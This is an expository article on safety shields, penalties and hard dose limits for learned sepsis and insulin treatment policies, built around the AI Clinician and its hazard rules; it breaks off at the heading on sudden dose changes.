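# Safety shields and hard limits for learned treatment policies

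## Learned treatment policies and where a shield sits

A learned treatment policy is a computer program that recommends treatments, usually drug doses, using a rule learned from patient records or simulated patients. Older dosing software follows rules that people wrote. Researchers have trained learned policies to set fluids and blood pressure drugs in sepsis and insulin in diabetes, and to control mechanical ventilation and anesthesia. A safety shield is a separate layer that checks every recommendation against fixed limits before it reaches a clinician or a pump, and blocks or changes any that breaks a limit.

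### The vocabulary, through one system

Most learned treatment policies come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning for sequences of decisions whose results appear late. A typical case is sepsis, an infection so severe that organs begin to fail. Blood pressure often falls, and clinicians raise it with intravenous fluids and with vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels. How much of each to give, and when, is still in dispute. *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that recommends a dose of each every four hours. The program, called the AI Clinician, was built from data on 17,083 intensive care admissions at one Boston teaching hospital.

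The *state* is the information the program receives about the patient at one decision. Here, a clustering algorithm uses 48 variables, including age, vital signs, laboratory results and current drugs, to assign the patient to one of 750 groups with similar values. An *action* is one recommendation, which combines a vasopressor dose level with a fluid dose level. The researchers divided each treatment into five levels (none, plus the four quartiles of the doses that clinicians had used), giving 25 possible actions. The top levels are broad, covering every vasopressor dose above 0.45 micrograms per kilogram per minute and every fluid volume above 530 mL in four hours.

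The *reward* is the score that a policy is trained to maximize. For the AI Clinician, it is +100 at the end of the record if the patient was alive at 90 days and −100 if the patient died, with no reward before then. Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, point out that this reward includes no target for blood pressure.

The *policy* is the finished rule, in this case little more than a table with 750 rows and one recommended cell of the grid in each. Filling in the table takes one more quantity, the *action value* Q(s, a). This is the total reward to expect after action a in state s, if the policy π makes all the later decisions:

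$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^{k}\,r_{t+k}\;\middle|\;s_t=s,\ a_t=a\right]$$

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for slightly less; the AI Clinician uses 0.99 per step. Without the discount, if 80 of every 100 patients survive after a certain dose in a certain state, the value of that dose is 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 100 = 60. If 50 survive, it is 0. In each state, the learned policy takes the action with the highest value.

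To estimate these values, Komorowski and colleagues counted how often each action had led from one state to another, turned the counts into probabilities, and solved for the best policy. On a second set of 79,073 admissions, the policy recommended vasopressors 30% of the time, while clinicians had used them 17% of the time. The method assumes that the current state contains everything relevant about the past. Habli and colleagues note that the program therefore ignores earlier states and could recommend sudden changes in vasopressor dose that go against usual practice.

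### Why the policy can favor doses that clinicians rarely gave

A program learning to treat sepsis cannot experiment on patients until it finds a good strategy. Most work in healthcare therefore uses *offline reinforcement learning*, in which the program learns only from recorded treatments and outcomes. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, explains that this is because unsafe exploration is unacceptable, and warns that the resulting policy may recommend rare actions exactly where the data support them least.

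Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018) observed this in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*. Using data from 19,275 sepsis patients and the same kind of five-by-five grid, they found that learned policies tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. This makes little clinical sense, but it follows from how the values were calculated. Almost all of the sickest patients had received aggressive treatment and many of them had died, so aggressive treatment had a low estimated value, based on many cases. Almost none had received minimal treatment, so there were no recorded bad outcomes to lower its estimated value.

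The same thing can happen with doses that clinicians gave only a handful of times. *How Consistent are Clinicians?* (2024) lists among the known weaknesses of these methods a 2019 suggestion that common treatments of the severely ill have consistently low rewards, while rarer ones can have high but noisy estimated values. Suppose that half the patients in some state die regardless of treatment. A dose with a thousand records will have an estimated value close to 0, but a dose with five records will have an estimate of +100 about once in 32 tries, by chance. Because the policy picks the highest of 25 estimates in every state, it tends to pick doses whose estimates are high by chance.

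Komorowski and colleagues knew of the danger and dropped transitions that occurred fewer than five times, so that their policy would choose among options clinicians had used relatively often. This helps, but five is a low threshold for a table of 18,750 state-action pairs. Newer offline algorithms lower the estimated value of actions with little support in the data. Zhao judges that this reduces extrapolation but cannot correct a confounded record, where sicker patients received more drug and died more often for reasons the data only partly capture.

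Learned policies can also be unstable. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and repeated the sorting from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only about 26% of treatment choices. When they let a program control only intubation, it recommended intubation noticeably more often than clinicians did, apparently because it had learned to recognize patients who needed more care and intubation was the only treatment available. The excess disappeared once the program could also choose fluids and vasopressors. These results don't prove that a given policy is dangerous, but they do mean that a high estimated value is weak evidence that a dose is safe, and that a safety check should rest on something other than the same estimates.

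### What a shield is

A shield can leave the policy unchanged and act on its output. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a policy as assigning one action to each state, and a shield as assigning a *set* of allowed actions to each state. The shield lets the policy's action through if it is in the set, and otherwise replaces it with an action from the set.

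*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) provides a medical example. One of the hazards it defines for the AI Clinician is giving the maximum vasopressor dose to a patient whose mean arterial pressure (MAP, the average over a heartbeat) is above 95 mmHg. If the top vasopressor level in the grid stands for the maximum dose, a shield with that single limit would allow 20 of the 25 cells when MAP is above 95, and all 25 otherwise. When the shield blocks the top dose, the system needs a *fallback action*, the treatment to deliver or show in its place. The shield also needs the patient's actual MAP, because a single one of the 750 patient groups could easily contain people on both sides of 95.

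The patient record is turned into a state, the policy uses that state to recommend a treatment, and the shield checks the recommendation before a person or device acts on it. With the AI Clinician, a doctor makes the final decision. Habli and colleagues see a problem with relying on the doctor as the safeguard, because doctors either take the time to form their own opinion, in which case the program adds little, or accept its advice blindly. In insulin dosing, a pump can act on the recommendation without anyone reading each dose. *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a study on simulated diabetes care, places its shield here, as a wrapper that intercepts the actions of an already trained policy, forecasts where they would lead, and flags the dangerous ones.

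Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, describe two positions for a shield. It can stand before the policy and give it a list of safe actions to choose from, or stand after it and correct only unsafe choices. Both aim at what they call minimum interference, meaning that the shield forbids an action only if it could endanger safe behavior. Neither position requires understanding how the policy works internally, which is much of the appeal when the policy is a neural network. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) states that the decisions are safe within the assumed model. The guarantee therefore does not hold if the model of the patient is wrong.

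The idea of a shield is older than its use in machine learning. Safety engineers have long written constraints that keep a system out of unsafe states or bring it back from them, and makers of infusion pumps kept critical software tightly defined so that it would behave predictably. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the run-time shield from earlier work by Bloem and others for reinforcement learning. As of 2026, learned dosing is still mostly a research subject. Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* that most of the data on individualized fluid strategies are retrospective and hypothesis-generating, and Zhao writes that the wider field has many policies but little intervention evidence.

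### Penalty, average limit, block

Blocking is one of three common ways to impose a limit, and the other two are easy to mistake for it.

A *penalty* subtracts points from the reward whenever an action breaks the limit. Festor and colleagues retrained the AI Clinician with a 30-point penalty for every decision that matched one of four hazardous scenarios. Across 984,269 decision points, the number of hazardous recommendations fell by about 6%, from 20,079 to 18,929, so the penalty reduced them but did not prohibit them.

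The size of the penalty may explain this. Survival and death are 200 points apart on the AI Clinician's original scale, so a 30-point penalty is equivalent to 15 percentage points of survival. Ignoring discounting, the policy will still choose the forbidden dose wherever it estimates a larger gain than that, and estimates for rare doses are the most likely to be inflated. A bigger penalty makes such choices less likely, but it can also outweigh the survival reward, and a policy may still accept one violation now to avoid two later. Zhao advises never encoding hard clinical exclusions only as large negative rewards, since optimization can accept those penalties in exchange for gains elsewhere.

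The second way is a *constrained Markov decision process*. It keeps the violations out of the reward and gives them a budget of their own:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,r(s_t,a_t)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{t}c(s_t,a_t)\right]\le d$$

Here c is a cost, for instance 1 for each decision that breaks the limit, and d is the highest expected total cost that the designer will accept. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists this among the most popular of seven common ways to write a safety constraint. One reason is that it is convenient to train with. Training can subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight until the average total cost is no more than d, so in practice the method is often a penalty whose weight is tuned automatically.

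The problem is that 𝔼 averages over patients as well as over chance. Suppose d is 0.5 violations per patient and the policy treats ten patients. If nine have no violations and the tenth has five, the average is 5 ÷ 10 = 0.5, and the policy has met its constraint. *Safe Score Matching* (Li, Kim and Herbert, 2026) states formally that because the constraint aggregates over starting states and trajectories, even an optimal policy can satisfy it while individual trajectories break the limit. The five violations would not necessarily fall on a random patient, because an optimizer allows violations where the estimated benefit per violation is highest. In patient records, that may well be among a small group of very sick people for whom the data are least informative.

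The survey by Wachi and colleagues includes stricter formulas. One requires each trajectory's total cost to stay within budget with probability 1. With a budget of two violations, the tenth patient could no longer suffer five, though all ten could now suffer two. Another requires the cost to stay under its threshold at every step with probability 1. This corresponds to a *hard limit*, a line that no recommendation may cross whatever benefit the policy expects. But a formula in the training objective describes what the designer wants from training. Li and colleagues make this clear about their own method. The constraint is hard in the formulation, but the program learns its safety estimates from data, so they still have to measure how safe the trained policy is.

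A *run-time block* is the third way, and it does not depend on how training went. In *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, Tomashevskiy (2026) describes a block that estimates the cost of each action the policy proposes. If the cost is at or below a threshold, the block carries out the action; otherwise it carries out a fallback. In four simulated driving tasks, adding such a layer to a trained policy, without retraining, cut the average collision rate from 0.0822 to 0.0069. The comparison isolates the block's effect because the underlying policy was the same. The result may not carry over to patients, since a driving simulator provides the distances between vehicles directly, while no hospital record provides the state of a patient's circulation that way. Tomashevskiy treats constrained training and the run-time block as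 complements. A constrained policy proposes fewer unsafe actions, and the shield stops those that remain, provided that the cost estimate is accurate and an acceptable fallback exists.

A shield that acts at run time is a hard limit only if it makes the probability of a forbidden action exactly zero. The diabetes shield in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning* adds finite bonuses and penalties to the policy's scores for each action before converting the scores to probabilities, so a risky dose becomes unlikely but remains possible. If the penalty were 5, for example, a dose that the policy would have chosen 90% of the time would still be chosen about 6% of the time.

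*ProSh* (2025) shows how a true block can sacrifice reward, using a toy problem with a cost budget of 0.5. The best policy under the average constraint takes the risky action half the time, for an expected cost of 0.5 and an expected reward of 0.5. A classic shield would forbid the risky action and give up that reward. This loss seems acceptable in an intensive care unit, where few people would defend a policy that flips a coin over whether to give a dangerous dose, as long as the dose really is dangerous. If the limit is in the wrong place, a block withholds the treatment from every patient on the wrong side of the line, including those who needed it, whereas a large expected benefit can still outweigh a penalty.

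## Turning a clinical hazard into a rule

Clinicians describe dangers in words, such as leaving a patient in shock untreated, but a shield needs conditions that a computer can check against the numbers in a record. The original AI Clinician had no such conditions. According to the University of York's *Rewards and reprimands* (2022), Yan Jia, a safety researcher on the project, identified this as a hazard in itself, because no fixed rule would stop the program from making an obviously dangerous decision. The clinicians on the team then chose situations they considered "unquestionably dangerous", and Festor and colleagues turned four of them into measurable hazards.

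### From a feared harm to a forbidden action

*Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems* (Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) sets out the steps for pumps that adjust insulin automatically. An analyst starts with a harm, such as a seizure caused by low blood glucose, and names the hazard that could lead to it, in this case too much insulin. The analyst then picks measurements that show the hazard approaching: glucose, insulin on board (insulin already given that is still acting), and how fast each is changing. Next, the analyst pairs each combination of measurements with each available action and marks the dangerous pairs. One resulting rule is not to increase insulin when glucose is below target and falling and insulin on board is above a threshold. The analyst can leave the threshold blank until the end.

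The same steps work for sepsis. The harm is organ failure and death after a long period of low blood pressure, the measurable condition is a low MAP, the threshold is 55 mmHg, and the forbidden action is giving no vasopressor and almost no fluid. Festor and colleagues call this scenario A. They derived the other three scenarios by asking what too much or too little of each treatment would look like. Two of the four also use central venous pressure (CVP), the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough measure of how much fluid is in the circulation.

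The researchers then checked 984,269 decision points in one Boston hospital's records to see how often each condition occurred and how often clinicians had taken the forbidden action.

| Hazard | Condition (pressures in mmHg) | Forbidden action | Times the condition occurred | Times clinicians took the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | MAP below 55 | No vasopressor, and fluid at 20 mL/hour or less | 29,089 | 15,630 (53.7%) |
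| B | MAP above 95 | Maximum vasopressor dose (above 0.65 micrograms/kg/min) | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| C | MAP 55 or below, and CVP 5 or below | No fluid | 661 | 356 (53.8%) |
| D | MAP 75 or above, CVP 15 or above, and more than 10 L of fluid accumulated | Maximum fluid dose (above 240 mL/hour) | 9,409 | 3,517 (37.4%) |

The paper reports 21,489 hazardous decisions by clinicians, about 2.2% of all decision points. The four counts in the last column add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more. The difference might come from decisions that matched two hazards and were counted twice, or from an error in the total.

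The dose limits also have to fit the actions the policy can choose. The original AI Clinician's top dose levels start at 0.45 micrograms/kg/min for vasopressors and about 130 mL/hour for fluid. Both are below the limits in the table, so a top-level recommendation could mean a dose on either side of the limit. A shield would have to forbid the whole level or require the policy to give an exact dose.

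Hazards A and C are failures to treat, which are harder for a shield to handle than overdoses. When a shield blocks an overdose, the patient gets less of the drug, but when it blocks "no treatment", the system has to recommend a treatment that someone must have chosen in advance.

### Writing the hazard as a formula

Engineers often write such rules in *signal temporal logic*, a notation for conditions on measurements that change over time. *A Logic-Based Learning Approach to Explore Diabetes Patient Behaviors* (2019) gives a simple example, □(cgm ≥ 70 ∧ cgm ≤ 180), which means that the reading from a continuous glucose monitor should always be between 70 and 180 mg/dL. Hazard A can be written in the same way:

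$$\Box\,\big(\mathrm{MAP}<55\;\Rightarrow\;\neg\,(v=0\,\wedge\,f\le 20)\big)$$

Here v is the recommended vasopressor dose and f is the recommended fluid rate in mL/hour. The box □ means "always", so the statement in brackets must be true at every decision. The arrow ⇒ means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The rule therefore means that whenever MAP is below 55, the recommendation must not combine zero vasopressor with 20 mL/hour of fluid or less. Eleven of the twelve insulin rules that Zhou and colleagues wrote also forbid an action in a given context. The other requires an action, which is to stop insulin when glucose falls below a threshold.

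When MAP is below 55, rule A forbids giving no vasopressor and little fluid. This is logically the same as requiring some vasopressor or more than 20 mL/hour of fluid, so 21 mL/hour satisfies the rule even for a patient with a MAP of 40. The rule is automatically satisfied whenever MAP is 55 or higher, which is about 97% of the time. Clinicians therefore complied with it at 98.4% of all decision points, but at only 46.3% of those where it applied. A reader who sees only the first figure would think that the rule describes normal practice.

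Writing rules as formulas also makes small mismatches between them easier to see. Festor and colleagues describe hazard C as a subset of hazard A. This is nearly true of the patients covered, although at a MAP of exactly 55, rule C can apply and rule A cannot. It is not true of the actions, because giving a vasopressor but no fluid to a patient with a MAP of 50 and a CVP of 3 breaks rule C but complies with rule A.

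A computer can also check whether a set of rules ever leaves the policy with nothing to recommend, which is easy to do by hand for four rules but would not be for forty. For a patient with a MAP of 100, a CVP of 16 and 12 L of accumulated fluid, rule B removes the five cells of the AI Clinician's grid that contain the top vasopressor level, and rule D removes the five that contain the top fluid level. One cell is in both groups, so 16 of the 25 remain. The rules against undertreatment never apply at the same time as the rules against overtreatment, because MAP cannot be both below 56 and above 74.

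### What a deadline adds

Rule A as written applies at an instant. If MAP falls to 52 at 10:00 and a nurse starts a vasopressor at 10:40, a decision recorded at 10:00 counts as hazardous. A version with a deadline allows for the delay:

$$\Box\,\big(\mathrm{MAP}<55\;\Rightarrow\;\Diamond_{[0,\,1\,\mathrm{h}]}\,(v>0\,\vee\,f>20)\big)$$

The diamond ◇ means "eventually", its subscript gives the time window, and ∨ means "or". Under this formula, some treatment must begin within one hour after any reading below 55. This is closer to the danger that Festor and colleagues describe for hazard A, which is *sustained* untreated hypotension (low blood pressure). Their own rule has no minimum duration.

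The new formula has a fault of its own. If the pressure dips to 54 for ten minutes and recovers by itself, the rule still requires treatment within the hour, for a patient who no longer needs it. Adding recovery as a third way to comply fixes this:

$$\Box\,\big(\mathrm{MAP}<55\;\Rightarrow\;\Diamond_{[0,\,1\,\mathrm{h}]}\,(v>0\,\vee\,f>20\,\vee\,\mathrm{MAP}\ge 55)\big)$$

Now only a full hour of low pressure without treatment breaks the rule. The rule is still imperfect, because it would allow a patient whose pressure keeps moving between 53 and 55 to go untreated all day.

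Deadlines are harder for a shield than for a system that only raises alarms. Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards*, propose a monitor that would check a patient's care against formulas of this kind. They point out that an "eventually" rule gives no definite verdict until its window has closed. An alarm system can wait that long, but a shield has to judge a recommendation of "no treatment" at 10:00 without knowing what will happen by 11:00. In practice it would need a timer, and it would block "no treatment" at the last decision before time ran out. The AI Clinician makes a recommendation every four hours, so its last decision before 11:00 is the one at 10:00. The shield would have to block "no treatment" immediately, which would turn the one-hour rule back into the original rule, and the same would happen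 with any deadline shorter than the time between decisions.

The hour in these formulas is only an example. Wieruszewski and Jozwiak (2026) note in *Is arterial hypotension the real enemy in septic shock* that the main sepsis guideline calls for treatment to start immediately but has no formal recommendation on how quickly blood pressure should reach its target, so a rule-writer would have to choose the number without such a recommendation.

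A deadline can also apply to the patient's response. One of the monitors that Zhou and colleagues used for comparison requires that when glucose falls into the lowest tenth of a patient's readings, it must rise out of that range within a set time, such as 25 minutes. This rule can detect a treatment that is not working, but a shield cannot enforce it by blocking one dose, because no dose guarantees a response. The shield would need to forecast the effect of each dose.

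Franchini and colleagues also use a version of the logic that returns a number showing how far the patient is from the limit. In their example, the target range for systolic pressure is 110 to 140 mmHg, so a reading of 152 scores −12. On the same scale, a MAP of 54 would miss the limit in rule A by 1 and a MAP of 35 would miss it by 20. This would help a nurse decide which alert to answer first, although a hard limit applies to both patients in the same way. Some common instructions don't fit the basic notation, such as a requirement for five blood pressure measurements a day, which needs a separate counter. The design is a concept illustrated with an invented one-day trace, and it has not been deployed.

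### When half of real practice breaks the rule

Rule A classes clinicians' actions as unsafe in 53.7% of the cases where it applied. Either clinicians left thousands of dangerously low pressures untreated, or the rule omits something they knew.

Festor and colleagues investigated this by training a separate model for each hazard to predict when clinicians would take the forbidden action, then examining which patient characteristics the predictions relied on. For hazard A, these were lower organ failure scores, low lactate (a substance that builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen), no sedation, and little fluid given so far. The untreated patients tended to be less sick, and the researchers suggest that clinicians tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise relatively well. The pattern was similar for hazard C.

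Other explanations are possible. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment was being limited or withdrawn, but they acknowledge that some patients at the end of life remained in the data. For those patients, leaving a low pressure untreated may have been the agreed plan. Including them inflates the count of unsafe decisions and distorts what the AI learns. The researchers also mention time pressure and limited resources, which would make some of the cases real lapses in care. The records don't show how many cases each explanation accounts for, and the study did not compare outcomes after safe and unsafe decisions.

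The less-sick finding is still reason enough not to use rule A as a hard block in its present form. A shield applying it to those clinicians would have overridden 15,630 decisions, a substantial share of which were probably appropriate for the patient. A narrower rule might also require a second sign of trouble, such as lactate above 2 mmol/L, the level used in the definition of septic shock. That would avoid blocking decisions for many of the patients who were coping, but it would miss patients whose lactate nobody had measured, unless the rule treated a missing result as high.

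A rule can be right even if clinicians often break it. They broke rule D, against giving large volumes of fluid to patients who already have too much, in 37.4% of cases, and low urine output was one of the features associated with these violations. Festor and colleagues describe giving fluid for low urine output as a common decision that may be harmful and may not help the kidneys, so rule D may be right. Clinicians broke rule B 2.5% of the time, and some of those decisions were probably deliberate. Patients with certain brain injuries need a higher blood pressure, and after some brain hemorrhages doctors use vasopressors to raise it above normal. Other violations may have been mistakes, because clinicians broke rule B more often in sicker patients, who may have needed a high dose earlier and been left on it. An exception for brain injury would be easy to write, but it would protect only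 patients whose diagnosis is in the data the shield receives.

Frequent violations of a rule by clinicians are therefore a reason to look at the cases, but they can't show whether the clinicians or the rule was right. Determining that would take a review of individual charts by people who did not write the rule, or a credible comparison of outcomes.

### Where to put the threshold

The threshold of 55 is lower than most clinicians would expect. *Targeting and monitoring mean arterial pressure in critical illness* notes that intensive care units most commonly define hypotension as a MAP below 65. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that neither low nor high pressure has a clear threshold.

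The case for 55 is that 65 is a target, and a target makes a poor hard limit. *Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, Antonelli and colleagues, 2026), the current international sepsis guideline, recommends an initial MAP target of 65 mmHg in septic shock. It adds that nobody can hold MAP at exactly 65 and that a range of about 5 mmHg around it is reasonable. For patients aged 65 or older, it suggests 60 to 65. A shield that required more treatment whenever MAP was below 65 would override a doctor who followed the guideline and accepted a MAP of 62 in a 70-year-old.

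The evidence behind these targets also leaves room for disagreement. One trial compared a target of 65–70 with one of 80–85 and found no difference in deaths. Among patients with chronic high blood pressure, however, the share who needed dialysis or similar kidney support was 10.5 percentage points lower with the higher target. Another trial compared a target of 60–65 with usual care in patients aged 65 or older. Among the 2,463 patients analyzed, 90-day mortality was 41.0% with the lower target and 43.8% with usual care, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Prescott and colleagues' pooled analysis of older patients did find fewer deaths with lower targets (relative risk 0.89, 95% confidence interval 0.81 to 0.98). The best target in the first hour is unsettled, according to *The Implementation Gap in Early Septic Shock Resuscitation*. So the right MAP for a given patient might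 be 60 or 80, depending on age and history. A limit of 55 is below the whole disputed range, and few experts would object to using it to prompt a second look. But it does nothing for an untreated patient at 58 whose organs are failing.

Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison of the AI Clinician with human clinicians over a range of blood pressure thresholds. The AI made fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians for hazards A, B and D, while the difference for hazard C was not statistically significant. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on the choice of 55 or 95. The result for hazard C may reflect small numbers, since with 661 cases and a violation rate near one half, the test they used would not detect a difference smaller than about five percentage points. Hazard C also relies on CVP, which the researchers call a poor proxy for how much fluid a patient has, but the best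 one available in their data. These results don't show which threshold is clinically correct, since a policy can break a rule with the wrong threshold less often than clinicians do.

Another approach is to learn the threshold from data. Zhou and colleagues introduced faults into simulated insulin controllers, collected the runs that ended in dangerously high or low glucose, and set each threshold as close as possible to those runs while keeping all of them on the unsafe side. For example, if extra insulin led to low glucose in three runs, when insulin on board was 2.1, 2.6 and 3.0 units, the threshold would be just under 2.1 units. This method was possible because good glucose simulators exist, including one that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for preclinical testing.

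Sepsis has no comparable simulator, as Festor and colleagues point out, so a fitted threshold would have to come from patient records. The less-sick finding is a problem here too. If clinicians mostly left low pressure untreated in patients who were doing well, untreated low pressure will look safer in the records than it is, and the fitted threshold will be too low.

### What the 30-point penalty did

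Festor and colleagues enforced the four rules only through the 30-point penalty in retraining, with no layer to block actions that broke them. They chose 30 by trial and error, as the amount needed to change the policy.

| Who made the decisions | Hazardous decisions out of 984,269 |
|---|---|
| Clinicians | 21,489 |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 |
| AI Clinician retrained with the penalty | 18,929 |

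The retrained policy made 12% fewer hazardous choices than the clinicians, but about half of that improvement came before retraining. A shield with the same four rules would have blocked every hazardous recommendation that remained, provided it had each patient's actual MAP, CVP and fluid balance.

Besides the size of the penalty, a likely reason for the small effect is that the AI Clinician gives every patient in a group the same recommendation, assuming the retrained version kept those groups. Suppose one patient in ten in some group has a MAP below 55. The penalty for "no treatment" is then 30 points for that patient and zero for the other nine, an average of 3 points, and the policy may well keep recommending it for all ten. This can happen without anyone judging harm to that patient acceptable, because the grouping doesn't distinguish that patient from the others.

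The retrained policy also recommended more low doses of vasopressors. The researchers suggest it was correcting untreated low blood pressure, which would fit hazards A and C. But if the less-sick explanation is right, some of those extra doses would have gone to people who did not need them.

The paper concludes that the penalty improved safety without substantially reducing performance. The University of York post goes further, calling the retrained program's performance "great" in terms of expected survival. The reported values don't support that stronger claim because they use different rewards. The policy's estimated value was 99.5 before retraining, counting only survival, and 90 afterward, when the penalties were also subtracted. An average of about 0.32 hazardous decisions per patient, at 30 points each, would account for the whole 9.5-point drop with no additional deaths. Some of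 the drop could also reflect lower survival, but the two totals aren't enough to tell. Festor and colleagues warn that the estimate depends directly on the reward. A fair comparison would score both policies on survival alone.

The values are also too high to take literally. On the original scale, 99.5 would mean that almost nobody died, which is not believable for severe sepsis. The counts of hazardous recommendations are much firmer evidence than the values, because they don't depend on an estimate of what would have happened to the patients.

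### From guideline sentences to rules

The AI Clinician's rules came from expert opinion and the medical literature. Published guidelines seem an obvious alternative source, and language models can now do much of the work of translating them into rules. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had a model convert British guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer into executable rules. The model first listed the medical terms in each statement, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rule. For example, one statement advises doctors to consider an urgent CT scan for people aged 60 or over who have weight loss and any of seven other symptoms. The resulting rule checks for an age of at least 60, weight loss, and at least one of the seven symptoms.

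Three clinicians compared the rules with the original text and found most of them correct. The most common fault was a missing detail in an otherwise sensible rule, such as a dropped "urgent". In *Neuro-Symbolic Resolution of Recommendation Conflicts in Multimorbidity Clinical Guidelines*, Xie and Du (2026) applied a stricter standard to 565 rules from guidelines on a class of diabetes drugs, and 80.1% matched the source exactly. In 63 of the roughly 110 failures, the rule had lost context that the guideline gave elsewhere. For instance, a recommendation under the heading "Treatment for type 2 diabetes" could become a rule for everyone. Other rules had a reversed inequality, or "recommend" in place of "should be considered".

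An error rate of one in five may be tolerable in a first draft that clinicians will correct, but it would be dangerous in a shield. A reversed inequality in rule A, for example, would force treatment for patients with normal pressure but not for those in shock. Someone with clinical knowledge has to check every rule against its source.

Even a perfectly translated recommendation can make a bad hard limit. The sepsis guideline separates strong recommendations, which apply to nearly all patients, from conditional ones, which depend on the patient and the setting. Prescott and colleagues write that conditional recommendations are less likely to suit rigid enforcement. A strong one can be simple to encode. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), the official list of the same recommendations, includes a strong recommendation, backed by high-certainty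 evidence, against using starch solutions to restore fluid volume, which can be written as the formula "always not starch".

A strong recommendation can rest on weak evidence. The guideline strongly recommends giving antimicrobial drugs immediately in septic shock, ideally within one hour of recognizing it, but rates the certainty of the evidence as very low. This can be written as an "eventually within one hour" rule, but doing so drops the word "ideally" and makes the one-hour target a requirement. The rule would also need a recorded time at which somebody recognized the shock.

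### Who decides when experts disagree

Guidelines can disagree directly about fluid volume. For patients with septic shock or signs of poor blood flow, Prescott and colleagues suggest *at least* 30 mL/kg of fluid in the first three hours. They note that the European Society of Intensive Care Medicine's guideline suggests *up to* 30 mL/kg in the initial phase. The two are similar as advice to a doctor, but a shield that enforced both as hard limits over the same three hours would allow a 70 kg patient exactly 2,100 mL.

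Guideline panels settle such questions by voting. The sepsis panel had 69 members and required 80% agreement, so a recommendation could pass with 13 opposed. Where evidence was lacking, the panel sometimes reported what its members do, though it states that these reports are not guidance. For example, 86.6% of members at least sometimes give vasopressors through a peripheral line (a drip in a smaller vein, such as one in the arm). Of those who do, 46.6% use it for up to six hours, 13.8% for up to 24 hours, and 27.6% with no set time limit. A shield with a six-hour limit would block the current practice of about four in ten of the experts who use the method.

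Guidelines can also disagree when each one is sensible by itself. Across 12 guidelines on the diabetes drugs, Xie and Du found 37 pairs of rules that gave opposite advice for the same patients. Another 2,442 pairs conflicted only for patients who met both rules' conditions. For example, a patient might have both kidney disease, for which the drug is recommended, and low blood pressure, for which it is not. Logic software can find these conflicts, but a person has to decide which condition takes priority.

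For the AI Clinician, the clinicians on the research team decided what counted as dangerous, revising the scenarios over several rounds. This was reasonable for a research study, though it means that the people who built the system also defined its hazards. Franchini and colleagues propose that clinicians write the rules and that the robot applying them be unable to change them. That keeps clinicians in control but doesn't help when they disagree. Prescott and colleagues leave conditional recommendations to be adapted by local policy, so in practice each hospital would probably decide for itself.

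It is probably safest to set hard limits outside the range where experts disagree and use warnings inside it. For fluids, Prescott and colleagues write that harm generally occurs at far more than 30 mL/kg, for example above 50. An upper limit near 50 would allow doctors to follow either society's advice, whereas a limit of 30 would enforce one society's advice over the other's. But a limit near 50 would also allow 40 mL/kg for a patient with heart failure, who may be harmed by much less. Festor and colleagues list fluid for patients with heart failure among the hazards that a fully developed system should consider, but none of their four rules mentions it.

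## Limits on dose, on change of dose and on accumulated drug

An upper limit on fluid, such as 50 mL/kg, is among the simplest rules a shield can apply, because checking it takes no forecast of how the patient will respond. The shield needs only the recommended dose and, for some rules, a record of earlier doses. Three limits of this kind are common:

$$a_t\le a_{\max}\qquad\qquad |a_t-a_{t-1}|\le\delta\qquad\qquad B_t+a_t\le B_{\max}$$

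Here a_t is the dose recommended now, a_{t−1} is the previous dose, and B_t is the amount of drug from earlier doses that is still active in the body. The first formula limits the size of a dose, the second limits the change from one dose to the next, and the third limits how much drug can build up. A designer can also leave dangerous doses out of the set of actions, so the policy cannot recommend them.

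### The largest dose

An absolute maximum dose blocks gross errors. *Offline Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe-Critical Decision Making in Healthcare* (Fang, Liu and Gong, 2024) reports that typical vasopressor doses are 0.1 to 0.2 micrograms/kg/min and that doses above 0.75 are associated with higher mortality. A learned policy tested in the paper exceeded 0.75 in 7.44% of its recommendations, compared with 2.27% for physicians. A ceiling of 0.75 would have blocked all of those recommendations, but also the physicians' high doses, some of which were probably a last resort for patients who had not responded to lower doses.

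Fang and colleagues also used a ceiling during training, penalizing the policy whenever it gave more than 2,000 mL of fluid in four hours or more than 1 microgram/kg/min of vasopressor. The trained policy almost stopped using vasopressors. Its highest dose was 0.0011 microgram/kg/min, about a hundredth of a typical dose. The researchers blame the crude penalty, which is the same for 2,100 mL as for 3,000 mL and ignores how well each patient tolerates the drug. But neither fault explains why the policy avoided small doses, which were not penalized, so the training method probably played a part. A shield with the same ceiling would have left ordinary doses unchanged.

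### Sudden changes of dose

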